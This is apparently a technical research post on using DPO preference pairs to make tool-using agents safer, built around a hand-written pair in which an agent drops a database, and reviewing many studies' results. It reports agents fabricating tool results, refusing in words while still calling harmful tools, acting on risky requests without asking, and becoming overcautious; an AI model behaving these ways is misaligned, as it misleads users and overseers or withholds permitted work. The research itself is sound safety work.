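Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested a similar setup in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. For the chosen responses, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts by always picking the most probable next token. The rejected responses came from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so only they were off-policy. The 8B model could therefore already produce every chosen response, and it almost certainly assigned most of them a higher probability than the rejected ones.

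| Training | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answers chosen over the smaller model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, smaller model's answers chosen over its own | 63.2 |

The gain was only 0.4 points, and the general reasoning score fell from 72.7 to 71.4. But reversing the pairs turned the gain into a loss, as one would expect if the direction of the difference mattered. Imitating the chosen answers did not help, so the rejected answers must have contributed something. This is the best evidence against the claim that a model can learn nothing from a pair it already ranks correctly.

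It is also very different from the database command. The smaller model's answers were real attempts at the task, with weaknesses that the larger model's answers can also have. For example, the larger model still sometimes makes a wrong step in a mathematics problem, so moving away from that error is obviously useful.

### From three headings to eighty-one

In another experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs of answers that differed only in the number of sections with bold headings. The model had averaged 5.9 such sections per answer, and the training answers had only two or three, so both answers in each pair were unlike its usual output.

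| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over a different answer with 3 | 6.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning moved the model toward three headings, as expected from imitation. DPO increased the number of headings far beyond anything in the data, until the model made nearly every word a new heading. The model had correctly learned from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses that more headings are better, but nothing in the data showed how many were too many.

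A simple model shows how little training this takes. Suppose the number of headings $n$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean 5.9, and DPO multiplies the probability of each $n$ by $e^{an}$ and rescales. The result is another Poisson distribution, with mean $5.9\,e^{a}$. The margin of a pair with three headings against two is just $a$, and

$$5.9\,e^{a} = 81.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \approx 2.6$$

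At β = 0.1, a margin of 2.6 nats lowers the loss only from 0.69 to 0.57, and the pair keeps 87% of its initial gradient weight. The loss would saturate much too late to prevent the overshoot. By this point in this model, answers with exactly three headings have lost 67 nats of log-probability and answers with two have lost 70. Displacement can therefore also arise when training moves the policy toward the chosen response and then so far past it that the response becomes practically impossible.

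For an agent, the corresponding failure would be excessive caution. If the agent asks a question in every chosen response and acts in every rejected one, it could learn to ask repeatedly before even reading a file. A developer who measured only how often the agent destroys data would miss this problem.

### When a difference points mostly the wrong way

Geng and colleagues also analyze a case simple enough for a proof, in which a student model classifies points by which side of a plane they fall on. The student's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weight vector $\theta_0$ and the correct one, $\theta^*$. A teacher with weight vector $\theta_c$ supplies the chosen labels, and a less accurate teacher with weight vector $\theta_r$ supplies the rejected ones. The student trains on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two labels, without DPO's reference model or σ.

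Where the teachers agree, the pull and the push cancel. Where they disagree, the student moves toward the better teacher and away from the worse one, so on average it moves along

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The better teacher points more nearly in the correct direction, so $v$ always has a positive component along $\theta^*$, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of $v$ consists of the teachers' errors. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the three models' angles with $\theta^*$. The proof requires that

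$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\; e_0\cdot e_v$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's normalized weights and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The left side measures the useful signal. The right side is large if the difference between the teachers reinforces mistakes that the student already makes. With thousands of dimensions, random errors are almost perpendicular to one another, so the right side is usually close to zero.

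For a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, with all errors perpendicular, the useful part of $v$ has length 0.28 and the erroneous part 1.25. Moving along $v$ raises the student's accuracy to 80.2% at best. After that, the errors accumulate faster than the signal, and if training continued indefinitely, accuracy would fall to 57%, below that of both teachers. This is why the theorem specifies a limited number of steps.

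This model describes classification rather than tool use, but it shows that a pair can help for a while even when most of the difference between its responses is irrelevant. It assumes that the irrelevant parts are random, which is harder to defend when the rejected responses are disastrous tool calls written by hand. If the same developer types every rejected call, in the same style and with the same tool, these features recur across pairs, and training keeps shifting the language model in the same direction on them.

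### Making the rejected response worse

Experiments on ordinary chat and reasoning tasks suggest that increasing the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses soon stops helping. A catastrophic rejected response is attractive partly because it maximizes this contrast.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 answers per prompt from the model itself, so both sides of each pair were on-policy, and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt they selected seven answers: the best, the worst, the one nearest the average score, and those nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained each of four models on all 21 kinds of pair that these answers can form.

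With the best answer as the chosen response, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.1% on AlpacaEval 2 when the rejected answer was two standard deviations below average. When it was the worst of the 200, the win rate was 43.1%. A repetition with 400 samples per prompt gives a fuller picture:

| Rejected response | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0% |
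| Two standard deviations below average | 49.1% |
| One below average | 48.3% |
| Average | 48.2% |
| One above average | 42.3% |
| Two above average | 28.4% |

Training worked better with an average answer as the rejected response than with the worst one. Yet pairs with the worst answer had the lowest training loss of the six kinds of pairs for which Xiao and colleagues recorded loss curves. They also tried answers three and four standard deviations below average, which performed about as poorly as the worst. This adds little information because, if scores follow a normal distribution, most sets of 200 answers contain none that low, and the closest available answer is the worst one.

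They explain this by saying that an extreme gap in reward saturates the loss, but the gap they describe is in the scores of a separate reward model, and the DPO loss depends on the policy's log-ratios. They also used β = 0.01 for this model, so the margin would have to reach 460 nats to cut σ to 0.01. A more likely reason, which they did not test, is that the worst of several hundred answers is often broken in some unusual way, such as endless repetition, and learning to avoid this does little to improve normal answers.

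Even with the worst answers as the rejected responses, training did not lower the model's win rate below its initial 23.8%. But the chosen response was the best of 200 samples, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to imitate it. The experiment also varied the quality of the rejected answers, not their probability. The model produced all of them under normal sampling, and an answer as bad as the worst appeared about once in 200 samples, far more often than the model would drop a database.

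*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports a similar limit when both responses come from other models. For each UltraFeedback prompt, a reward model ranked five responses from best to worst. When the best response was chosen, rejecting the worst instead of the second best raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by about 3 points, from 33.6% to 36.5%. When the worst was rejected, choosing the best instead of the second worst raised the win rate by about 11 points, from 25.8% to 36.5%.

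The paper explains this with a formula for the policy that minimizes the loss when chosen and rejected responses come from independent distributions $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

It argues that two rejected distributions can give similar results if they differ only among responses that are rarely chosen. This can be badly wrong for a specific mistake. Suppose log folder deletions make up 0.1% of the chosen responses. If they also make up 0.1% of the rejected ones, the ratio is 1 and their probability barely changes. If they make up 20% of the rejected ones, the ratio is 1/200, and at β = 0.1 the formula raises it to the tenth power, which reduces their probability to almost zero. Average benchmark scores may not show this difference, because they mostly measure overall answer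 quality rather than whether the model still makes one particular error.

Geng and colleagues also found a plateau. They built 21 datasets by pairing answers from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, always with the larger model's answer as the chosen response. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on these datasets, so both answers in each pair were off-policy. Results improved as the quality gap grew to roughly 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Training on two of the datasets made the model worse, even though the gap was positive. In those datasets, the chosen answers came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from 32- and 14-billion-parameter models. All of these models were much stronger than the one being trained, and both the chosen and rejected answers lost log-probability.

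None of these experiments used rejected responses that came close to catastrophic actions. But their results give no reason to expect that a model would learn better from a disastrous rejected response than from one that is just clearly worse than the chosen response.

### A rejected response from somewhere else

In the database pair, the agent writes the chosen response and a developer writes the rejected one. In *3D-PROPERTIES*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested this combination of sources and the other three on 5,826 mathematics problems with two Baichuan2 models. The on-policy chosen and rejected solutions were the best and worst of eight samples, as judged by GPT-4. The off-policy chosen solutions came from the dataset, and the off-policy rejected solutions came from a small Qwen model.

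The table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks on held-out problems from the training dataset (MATH*) and on a separate test (SuperCLUE-Math). It lists the two scores separately because the paper's combined scores appear to swap the tests' weights for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Chosen / rejected | 13B, MATH* | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH* | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
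| Before DPO | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Own / own | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Dataset / own | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| **Own / Qwen** | **4.3** | **41.2** | **28.2** | **74.8** |
| Dataset / Qwen | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

The smaller model got worse on both tests when it was trained with its own solutions as the chosen responses and Qwen's as the rejected ones. The larger model improved on the kind of problem it had trained on but got worse on the other. Both models did better on both tests when the chosen responses stayed the same and the rejected ones were replaced with the model's own failures.

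The larger model is the cleaner test because it generated all the "own" solutions, which were then reused for the smaller model. Before training, it gave the chosen solutions an average log-probability of −0.35 per token and Qwen's solutions −1.12. These correspond to typical token probabilities of 71% and 33%, so the model already favored the chosen solutions, at least per token. DPO left the first average almost unchanged and lowered the second to −1.43. Over a 200-token solution, the log-probability falls by about 63 nats, more than enough to saturate the loss on that pair at β = 0.1.

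So the chosen responses did not become less probable, much as Razin and colleagues found for their sharply contrasting gold pairs. Training made Qwen's text less probable, which is what the loss rewards, but this is useful only to the extent that Qwen's mistakes resemble the model's own. Some of Qwen's solutions may even have been correct, in which case the model was learning to avoid correct mathematics in another model's wording.

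Yan and colleagues attribute the harm to the low initial probability of off-policy rejected responses. The experiment can't establish this, because Qwen's solutions also differed in quality, style and type of error. These solutions are also better examples of unfamiliar wording than of rare decisions, since the model often makes mathematical mistakes itself.

The clearest warning about safety data comes from the mirror image of the database pair. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, used GPT-4o's answers to 10,000 safety-related prompts as the chosen responses and the trained model's own answers as the rejected ones. Only the chosen side was off-policy. For comparison, they trained the same models on pairs in which both answers were the model's own and a reward model decided which was better. They then posed 100 harmful requests to each model and counted the share it answered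 in a fully harmful way:

| Model | GPT-4o chosen, own rejected | Both own |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52% | 3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66% | 29% |

The training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps on the GPT-4o pairs. It stayed fairly high and declined slowly for models trained on pairs of their own answers, yet those models were much safer. Without figures for the models before DPO, it is unclear whether the GPT-4o pairs made models more dangerous or just failed to make them safer.

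A simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from the models' own almost perfectly, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned superficial cues. In similar pairs with human-selected answers as the chosen responses, evening out length, formatting or relevance did not solve the problem.

Another possible cause is that the GPT-4o pairs always used the model's own answer as the rejected response, even if it was a good refusal. Making good refusals less likely could easily weaken a model's safety. The database pair doesn't have this flaw, because its rejected response really is worse.

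In the original human-labeled dataset, both answers in each pair came from other models, and people decided which was better. Training on these pairs produced harmful answers less often than training on the GPT-4o pairs in all six models, for example 22% against 53% in Llama-2-7B. An off-policy response is therefore not harmful in itself. Problems seem more likely when the chosen responses all come from one source and the rejected responses from another, since the model can then satisfy the loss by learning to tell the sources apart. A dataset that pairs agent-written questions with developer-written disasters has the same weakness, except that the off-policy text is on the rejected side.

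### Which differences carry a lesson

A preference pair can teach the agent something about its real mistakes if those mistakes share a flaw with the rejected response. Llama's answers improved when it was trained away from a smaller model's errors because it still made similar errors. The database pair can be useful in the same way. In the preferred response, the agent asks the user before anything is lost, and in the rejected one it runs the command without asking. Deleting the log folder without asking has the same flaw.

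But the responses also differ in who wrote them, which tool they use, whether they change anything, and how much they destroy. DPO receives no label for the difference the developer had in mind, so a model could separate the responses by any of these. Learning to avoid the developer's wording would leave the log folder as unsafe as before, and learning to avoid all deletion would make the agent useless for cleaning up disks.

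Safety tests by Geng and colleagues show that preference pairs can contain an unintended difference as well as the intended one. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs from three combinations of small models, chosen because the larger model in each was generally better. Before this training, Tülu-3-8B-SFT resisted 90.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

| Chosen over rejected | Resistance of chosen model | Resistance of rejected model | Tülu after training |
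|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B over 1B | 80.5% | 74.4% | 82.0% |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1% | 66.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.6% | 71.1% | 74.7% |

The last combination gave the largest gain on general benchmarks, from 57.2 to 63.4 on average, and the largest loss of resistance to jailbreaks. Geng and colleagues suggest that the model also learned the greater vulnerability of the model that wrote the chosen responses. This can't be the full explanation, because resistance also fell by 8 points with the Llama pairs, whose chosen responses came from the more resistant model. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which all three datasets shared, contributed too.

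Controls like those in the headings experiment could show which difference an agent has learned. A developer could replace the destructive command with a harmless database query, typed by the same person in the same style, keep the chosen response, and train a second copy of the agent. If log folder deletions fall just as much in that copy, the agent did not learn from the destruction of the database. If they fall only when the rejected call is destructive, the agent has learned something that applies beyond the two responses in the pair, and the developer should check whether it still deletes a test table on request.

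## What experiments with agents show

Most of the evidence so far comes from chat answers, mathematics and code. Experiments on agents are closer to the database pair because they measure what an agent does with its tools. But in nearly all of them, the rejected response showed a mistake the agent already made often.

### Breaking a habit with other models' runs

Plaut used DPO to make agents safer on ToolEmu's 144 simulated tasks, most of which are legitimate requests with a hidden risk. In one task, a user says that a patient "needs a larger dosage of Metformin now" but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B found an order for 1,000 mg twice a day and raised it to 1,500 mg without asking anyone. A scoring model, which rates safety and helpfulness separately from 0 to 3, gave this run 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness.

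To build the pairs, Plaut ran 27 models (a few of them compressed versions of the same model) on every task, which produced 3,888 runs. Two runs of the same task formed a safety pair if their safety scores differed by at least 2 points. Scoring with Qwen 3 32B gave 11,073 pairs, and scoring with GPT-5 mini gave 13,380. Plaut then trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on half the tasks and tested them on the other half. The test always used the scoring model that had not scored the training runs, so an agent could not do well by learning one scorer's quirks.

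These are the average scores over the four models and both scoring models, at β = 0.1:

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Safety pairs | 2.18 | 1.69 |
| Helpfulness pairs | 1.46 | 2.21 |
| Combined pairs | 1.97 | 1.71 |

Safety pairs raised the safety score by 0.83 points, and by more than a point at β = 0.05. After this training, Qwen 2.5 7B responded to the Metformin request by asking the user for the new dose.

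One of the four models, Mistral NeMo 12B, had produced none of the runs, so both sides of all its pairs were off-policy. Its safety score still rose by 0.88 points. The other three models, which had each produced only 144 of the 3,888 runs, gained between about 0.5 and 1.1 points.

The rejected runs must have been extremely improbable as exact strings. Plaut reports no log-probabilities, but suppose the agent's part of a run is 500 tokens long and averages −1.12 nats per token, the figure Yan and colleagues measured for another model's mathematics solutions. Its log-probability would then be −560, compared with −30 for the database command. So a very low log-probability doesn't prevent DPO from changing what an agent does.

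The decisions in those runs were common for the agents, even though the wording was mostly not their own. A rejected run in a safety pair has to score 0 or 1 for safety, and the four models averaged 1.35 before training. All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested typically acted at the first opportunity instead of finding out more. The agent almost never decides to drop the database, so Plaut's success with safety pairs is weak evidence that a catastrophic pair would work as well.

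Training on the helpfulness pairs left average helpfulness unchanged, and unhelpful runs were less common than unsafe ones to begin with. When Plaut used the same pairs on models that safety training had made less helpful, helpfulness rose from 1.69 to 1.83, and 84% of the safety gain remained. This fits the idea that training on a pair has more effect when the agent actually makes the mistake. But Plaut doesn't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective for some other reason.

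The experiments also did not include a model trained only to imitate the chosen responses. The safest runs came from OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and imitating those might have produced much of the improvement without any rejected responses.

### Safer and less useful

Across all the trained models, the change in helpfulness fell roughly linearly as the change in safety rose (R² = 0.77). This is unsurprising because a flat refusal usually scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. It can therefore be the chosen response in a safety pair, and nothing in those pairs discourages it.

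An agent can earn full marks for both safety and helpfulness by gathering information first and then acting, so the tasks don't force this trade-off. GPT-5.1 averaged over 2 on both scales with both scoring models. Plaut tried to teach this approach with combined pairs, whose chosen and rejected runs had to differ by at least 2 points in the average of safety and helpfulness. The resulting models fell on the same line as the others. Plaut suggests there may have been too little data, since only 2,093 or 3,580 pairs qualified, depending on the scoring model.

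The scoring rule may also have contributed. An agent that completes a task unsafely typically gets 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, an average of 1.5 or 2. Such a run could be the rejected response only if the chosen one averaged at least 3.5, but the scale stops at 3. So these agents' typical mistake never appeared as the rejected response in the combined pairs. The Metformin run, which averaged 2, could have been a chosen response.

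Safety nevertheless rose from 1.35 to 1.97 with the combined pairs. Rejected runs in these pairs could score at most 2 out of 6 points, so most of them were presumably unsafe attempts that also failed. Training against them seems to have made the agents less likely to take unsafe actions that succeed. Of Plaut's results, this comes closest to showing that training against one kind of mistake reduces another, although imitation of the chosen runs could also explain it.

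Other experiments suggest that the loss of helpfulness depends on the data. In *SaFeR-ToolKit*, the rejected responses were corrupted versions of good reasoning traces. DPO on these pairs improved both safety and helpfulness on average. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with the top mark for safety rose from 73.2% to 77.0%, and the share with the top mark for helpfulness rose from 61.6% to 73.2%. The chosen traces led to answers that were meant to be both safe and helpful, and corrupting a trace could damage either quality, so a model that refused everything would not have matched the preferences in these pairs. But the "tools" in this study are steps of written reasoning, and the model never acts on anything outside the conversation. The paper also gives no result for further fine-tuning on the chosen traces alone, so the rejected traces may have contributed little.

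### Training against excessive caution

A developer can add pairs in which the rejected response is too cautious. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this for ReCall-7B, an agent that invented tools. It had learned to use tools through reinforcement learning. When a user named a tool that the agent didn't have, it pretended to use the tool or otherwise fabricated a result in 90.2% of cases. When it had only an irrelevant tool, it did so every time.

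In one kind of pair, the chosen response admitted that the tool was missing and the rejected response made up the tool and its output. In another, the tool was available, the chosen response called it, and the rejected response evaded the request. DPO on both kinds changed the results as follows:

| | Fabrication, no tool | Fabrication, irrelevant tool | Tool-use reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCall-7B | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
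| With an added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| After DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Training against fabrication worked much better than telling the agent not to use tools it didn't have. Here too, the agent showed the rejected behavior almost constantly.

The pairs meant to discourage evasion are more like the database pair. An agent that invents tools when it has none probably seldom refuses to use one it has, so the rejected responses in these pairs were probably decisions it rarely made. The pairs were supposed to keep the agent useful, but its reward on tool-use tasks still fell by about a quarter. Yin and colleagues did not train without these pairs, so the loss might have been larger without them.

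In *ToolRLA*, Liu (2026) built similar pairs for a system for investment advisers after the problem had appeared. Liu sampled four to six answers per question from the model itself and had compliance officers compare them, which produced 2,038 pairs. The pairs covered the wording of answers, not tool calls. In a typical case, a client had withdrawn $500,000, and the model speculated that she might be losing confidence in the market. The officers wanted the answer to report the withdrawal without the speculation.

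After the first round of DPO, the model's rate of excessive refusals was 8%. Liu then added about 300 pairs that favored a helpful answer over an overcautious one and raised β from 0.1 to 0.2. The rate fell to 1.5% on an internal benchmark. The new pairs addressed a mistake the model was by then actually making. The higher β could also have helped, since a pair at β = 0.2 saturates after a margin of 23 nats instead of 46. Liu made both changes together, so their separate effects are unknown.

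Training that compares an agent's own attempts automatically adjusts to the agent's current faults. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt each task four times. A judge model compared every pair of attempts, and the attempts it preferred received higher rewards in reinforcement learning. The agents also had an optional written safety check and a tool for refusing.

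Qwen2.5-7B had complied with too many harmful tasks, and its harm score fell from 0.18 to 0.09. Phi-4 had refused too many harmless tasks, and its refusals of them fell by 56%, though it also became somewhat less safe. The same procedure moved the two agents in opposite directions because it compared actions each agent had taken. A fixed set of handwritten examples of disastrous behavior pushes every agent in the same direction, including one that already refuses too much.

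### Where the two responses part

An agent's run can contain many harmless steps and one dangerous one. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong et al., 2026) tested whether DPO works better when a pair contains only that step. The agent, Qwen3-VL-32B, does simulated household chores from the IS-Bench benchmark, with hazards such as wiping a running electric fan with a wet towel or leaving a tap on.

They built each pair from the agent's own unsafe behavior in four steps:

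1. The simulator detects that the agent has broken, or is about to break, a safety condition.
2. GPT-4o identifies the step responsible and writes a short hint, and the simulator returns to the moment before that step.
3. The agent reads the hint and proposes a new action, such as switching off the fan.
4. The hint is deleted, and the new action becomes the chosen response to the original prompt, with the agent's earlier action as the rejected one.

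The loss was ordinary DPO, after a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen actions. For comparison, Lee and colleagues ran DPO on whole safe and unsafe trajectories, once with any outcome and once only with trajectories that completed the task. They counted how often each agent completed a task without breaking a safety condition:

| Training | 32 test tasks | Extra object in the scene | Different target object |
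|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| DPO, whole trajectories | 0.0% | 11.8% | 7.5% |
| DPO, whole successful trajectories | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.3% |
| SFT on safe actions | 21.9% | 34.7% | 43.4% |
| SFT, then DPO on single steps | 28.1% | 35.5% | 46.9% |

Training on pairs that differ at a single step worked far better than training on whole trajectories in all three tests. The supervised warm-up can't explain this, because DPO on the single-step pairs reached 25.0% on the test tasks without the warm-up.

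Saturation may be one reason. Episodes averaged about eight decisions. Suppose that each decision has the same number of tokens, that training lowers the log-probability of every rejected token equally, and that the log-probability of the chosen response doesn't change. When the margin of a whole trajectory reaches 46 nats, less than 6 come from the unsafe step, and the other 40 or so come from steps that may have been good. In a single-step pair, all 46 come from the unsafe action.

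Another possible reason is that the chosen actions in the single-step pairs came from an agent that had just read GPT-4o's advice, while the trajectories came from the agent working unaided. Fine-tuning alone on the advised actions reached 21.9%, so much of the improvement probably comes from the advice. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of where the two responses diverge.

The additional benefit of the rejected responses is much less certain. On the 32 test tasks, the difference between 28.1% and 21.9% is two tasks, nine against seven. Lee and colleagues trained each agent with a single random seed and used the same 32 tasks to choose which checkpoint to report. Twenty training steps after the best checkpoint, the rate had dropped from 28.1% to 16.1%. The gap between the two methods is about one task in 147 with an extra object in the scene, and about five in 138 with a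 different target object.

When Lee and colleagues left the hint in the training prompts and then tested the agent without it, the rate of safe success fell from 28.1% to 13.8%. A developer who prompts an agent to write a destructive call should therefore remove that instruction before training, so that the pair applies to the situation the agent will face.

The agent itself produced all the rejected actions, in both the single-step pairs and the trajectories, so the experiment doesn't show how training changes when the rejected side becomes less probable. In the single-step pairs, the agent did the wrong thing by default and needed advice to do the right one, whereas the agent in the database pair already asks about the backups.

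### Hazards without any pairs

Lee and colleagues also applied their method to SafetyALFRED, another household benchmark, and built new pairs for it. Their method produced pairs for only three of its five kinds of hazard, which makes it possible to see whether training helped with the other two. The table gives the share of hazards that the agent handled correctly:

| Hazard | Training pairs | Before | After |
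|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 123 | 3.4% | 42.8% |
| Misuse of appliances | 100 | 4.8% | 20.2% |
| Poor hygiene | 144 | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| Spoiled food | 0 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Falls and trips | 0 | 0.0% | 7.8% |

The agent learned to deal with the hazards in its pairs and improved little or not at all on the others. If learning to avoid property damage doesn't help an agent keep food from spoiling, the agent probably didn't learn general caution. This suggests that training on a pair about dropping a database may not also stop an agent from deleting log folders.

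But these two hazards may have been harder. The method produced no pairs for them because it could not obtain a correct action to contrast with a wrong one, even with a hint naming the type of hazard. Deleting a log folder and dropping a database are also more alike than spoiled food and a damaged appliance, since both involve destroying data without checking.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

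The chosen response in the database pair is mostly text, while the rejected one is a tool call. An agent could learn to write the cautious text and still make the call. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open-weight models harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool that could fetch the page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also refused the request in writing in the same turn. The share ranged from zero for Mistral-7B to 46.6% for Mistral NeMo 12B.

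They then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. None of the training examples contained a tool call, so any change in tool use had to carry over from text. They used supervised fine-tuning without preference pairs and ran one random seed per model.

In three models, the lesson carried over well. Mistral NeMo 12B made harmful calls less often by 61.5 percentage points, Hermes-3 by 54.8 and Llama-3.1-8B by 19.6, and all three still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. The other four had problems:

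- Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also used the tool for only 80.7% of harmless requests.
- Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool for harmless requests.
- Qwen2.5-7B began to repeat the tokens that open a tool call.

Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B might have looked like the safest models in the study if it had not included harmless requests, because an agent that never uses its tool makes no harmful calls.

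Counting calls to one tool can also mislead because a model may do harm without that tool. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but in 59.5% of all cases it gave a harmful answer from memory without fetching anything. An agent trained to avoid the database tool could likewise do the same damage from the command line. Nawal and colleagues studied a tool that only reads pages, and it is unclear whether written refusals would work as well with tools that delete things.

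### The same pair in two agents

None of these experiments varies only the probability that the agent gives to the rejected call. Doing so is hard because probability usually changes along with something else. More destructive actions tend to be rarer, and a call from another model differs in style as well as in probability. If an agent learned less from a rejected call that drops a database than from one that deletes a log folder, the cause could be the action's rarity, its severity or the tool involved.

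One solution is to keep the pair the same and change the agent. A developer could fine-tune one copy on a few simulated runs that end with the database command, until that copy drops the database in about 5% of tests. A second copy would get the same amount of fine-tuning on harmless runs and would still almost never drop the database. Both copies would then go through DPO on identical pairs, each with its own starting weights as the reference model. Ren and Sutherland made rejected chat answers more probable in a similar way, but they measured how probability shifted among responses and did not test whether a model stopped making related mistakes.

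The developer would mainly compare how often each copy deletes the log folder before and after DPO. They would also have to check that the fine-tuning had not changed that rate, since teaching an agent to drop databases could easily make it more careless in general. For each copy, detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% takes about 900 runs before DPO and another 900 after it, many times more than the 32 test tasks in *SafeBranch*. Some of the runs should again be requests for which deletion is correct, such as removing an old test table.

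## Changes to the loss and to the pairs

A developer who already has a set of database pairs can change how DPO uses them without waiting for that experiment. Let $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ be the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, so that the margin is $m = \Delta_c - \Delta_r$ and a pair's loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. Most published remedies keep $\Delta_c$ from falling, limit the influence of $\Delta_r$, or set a value at which the margin should stop growing. Researchers have tested them mainly on chat, mathematics and instruction following, so their effects on the database pair have to be calculated, here with $\beta = 0.1$ unless stated otherwise.

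### Holding up the chosen response

The simplest change adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

The weight on the chosen response's gradient is then $\beta\sigma(-\beta m) + \alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the weight starts at 1.05 instead of 0.05, and it is still 1.001 after the log-probability of the database command has fallen by 46 nats. The agent keeps learning to list the backups and ask, even though the pair is saturated.

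But SFT now supplies 95% of the pull from the first step. Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model this way for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. The chosen responses approached a probability of 1, and the policy moved far from the reference model. The agent could end up the same way, reciting one particular question about backups. A hundred passes is extreme, but the result also depends heavily on α. In their maps of the loss, values of 0.01 and 0.1 left DPO's weaknesses in place, 1 worked well, and 10 pulled the policy far away. These values assume that the SFT term is summed over tokens. If the developer instead averages it over a 60-token response, an α of 1 adds only 0.017 to the weight.

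The DPO-Positive loss intervenes only when the chosen response drops below its starting probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\left[\Delta_c - \Delta_r - \lambda\max(0, -\Delta_c)\right]\big)$$

While $\Delta_c$ is positive, DPO-Positive is the same as ordinary DPO. Once $\Delta_c$ is negative, the loss puts $1+\lambda$ times as much weight on raising the chosen response's log-probability as on lowering the rejected one's. Suppose $\lambda$ is 5, the chosen response has lost 10 nats and the rejected command has lost 56. The ordinary DPO loss is then 0.01, which looks like success, but the DPO-Positive loss is 0.91, higher than at the start of training.

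In a toy problem with four possible responses per prompt, Cho and colleagues found that DPO-Positive kept the chosen response's probability from falling but hardly raised it. Some responses outside the pairs still gained probability. Keeping the chosen response at its current probability may be enough for an agent that already asks about the backups. However, both methods protect only one exact string, so the agent's other careful answers can still lose probability.

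### Limiting the push on the rejected response

In Gate-DPO, Mouiche and Bahi weaken the push on already improbable rejected responses by multiplying the rejected log-ratio by a gate $g$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\left[\Delta_c - g\,\Delta_r\right]\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(\kappa(s-\tau)\big)$$

Here $s$ summarizes how probable the response's tokens currently are, τ is the value of $s$ at which the gate is half closed, and κ, set to 50, controls how sharply the gate closes. $s$ is either the geometric mean of the token probabilities, with τ at 0.10, or their 10th percentile, with τ at 0.005. Zhang and colleagues had already used a nearly identical gate, based on the average log-probability per token, for their vision-language model.

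The gate scales down the push on the rejected response by the factor $g$. It also slows the growth of the margin inside the loss, so the gradient on the chosen response shrinks more slowly. If $g$ is 0.5, a 46-nat fall in the rejected response's log-probability counts as 23 nats, and the weight on the chosen gradient is 0.009 instead of 0.001.

Rewriting the direction of the update shows how close this is to adding an SFT term:

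$$\nabla\log\pi(y_c) - g\,\nabla\log\pi(y_r) = g\left[\nabla\log\pi(y_c) - \nabla\log\pi(y_r)\right] + (1-g)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_c)$$

A gate of 0.65 therefore gives 65% of a DPO update plus 35% of an SFT update on the chosen response.

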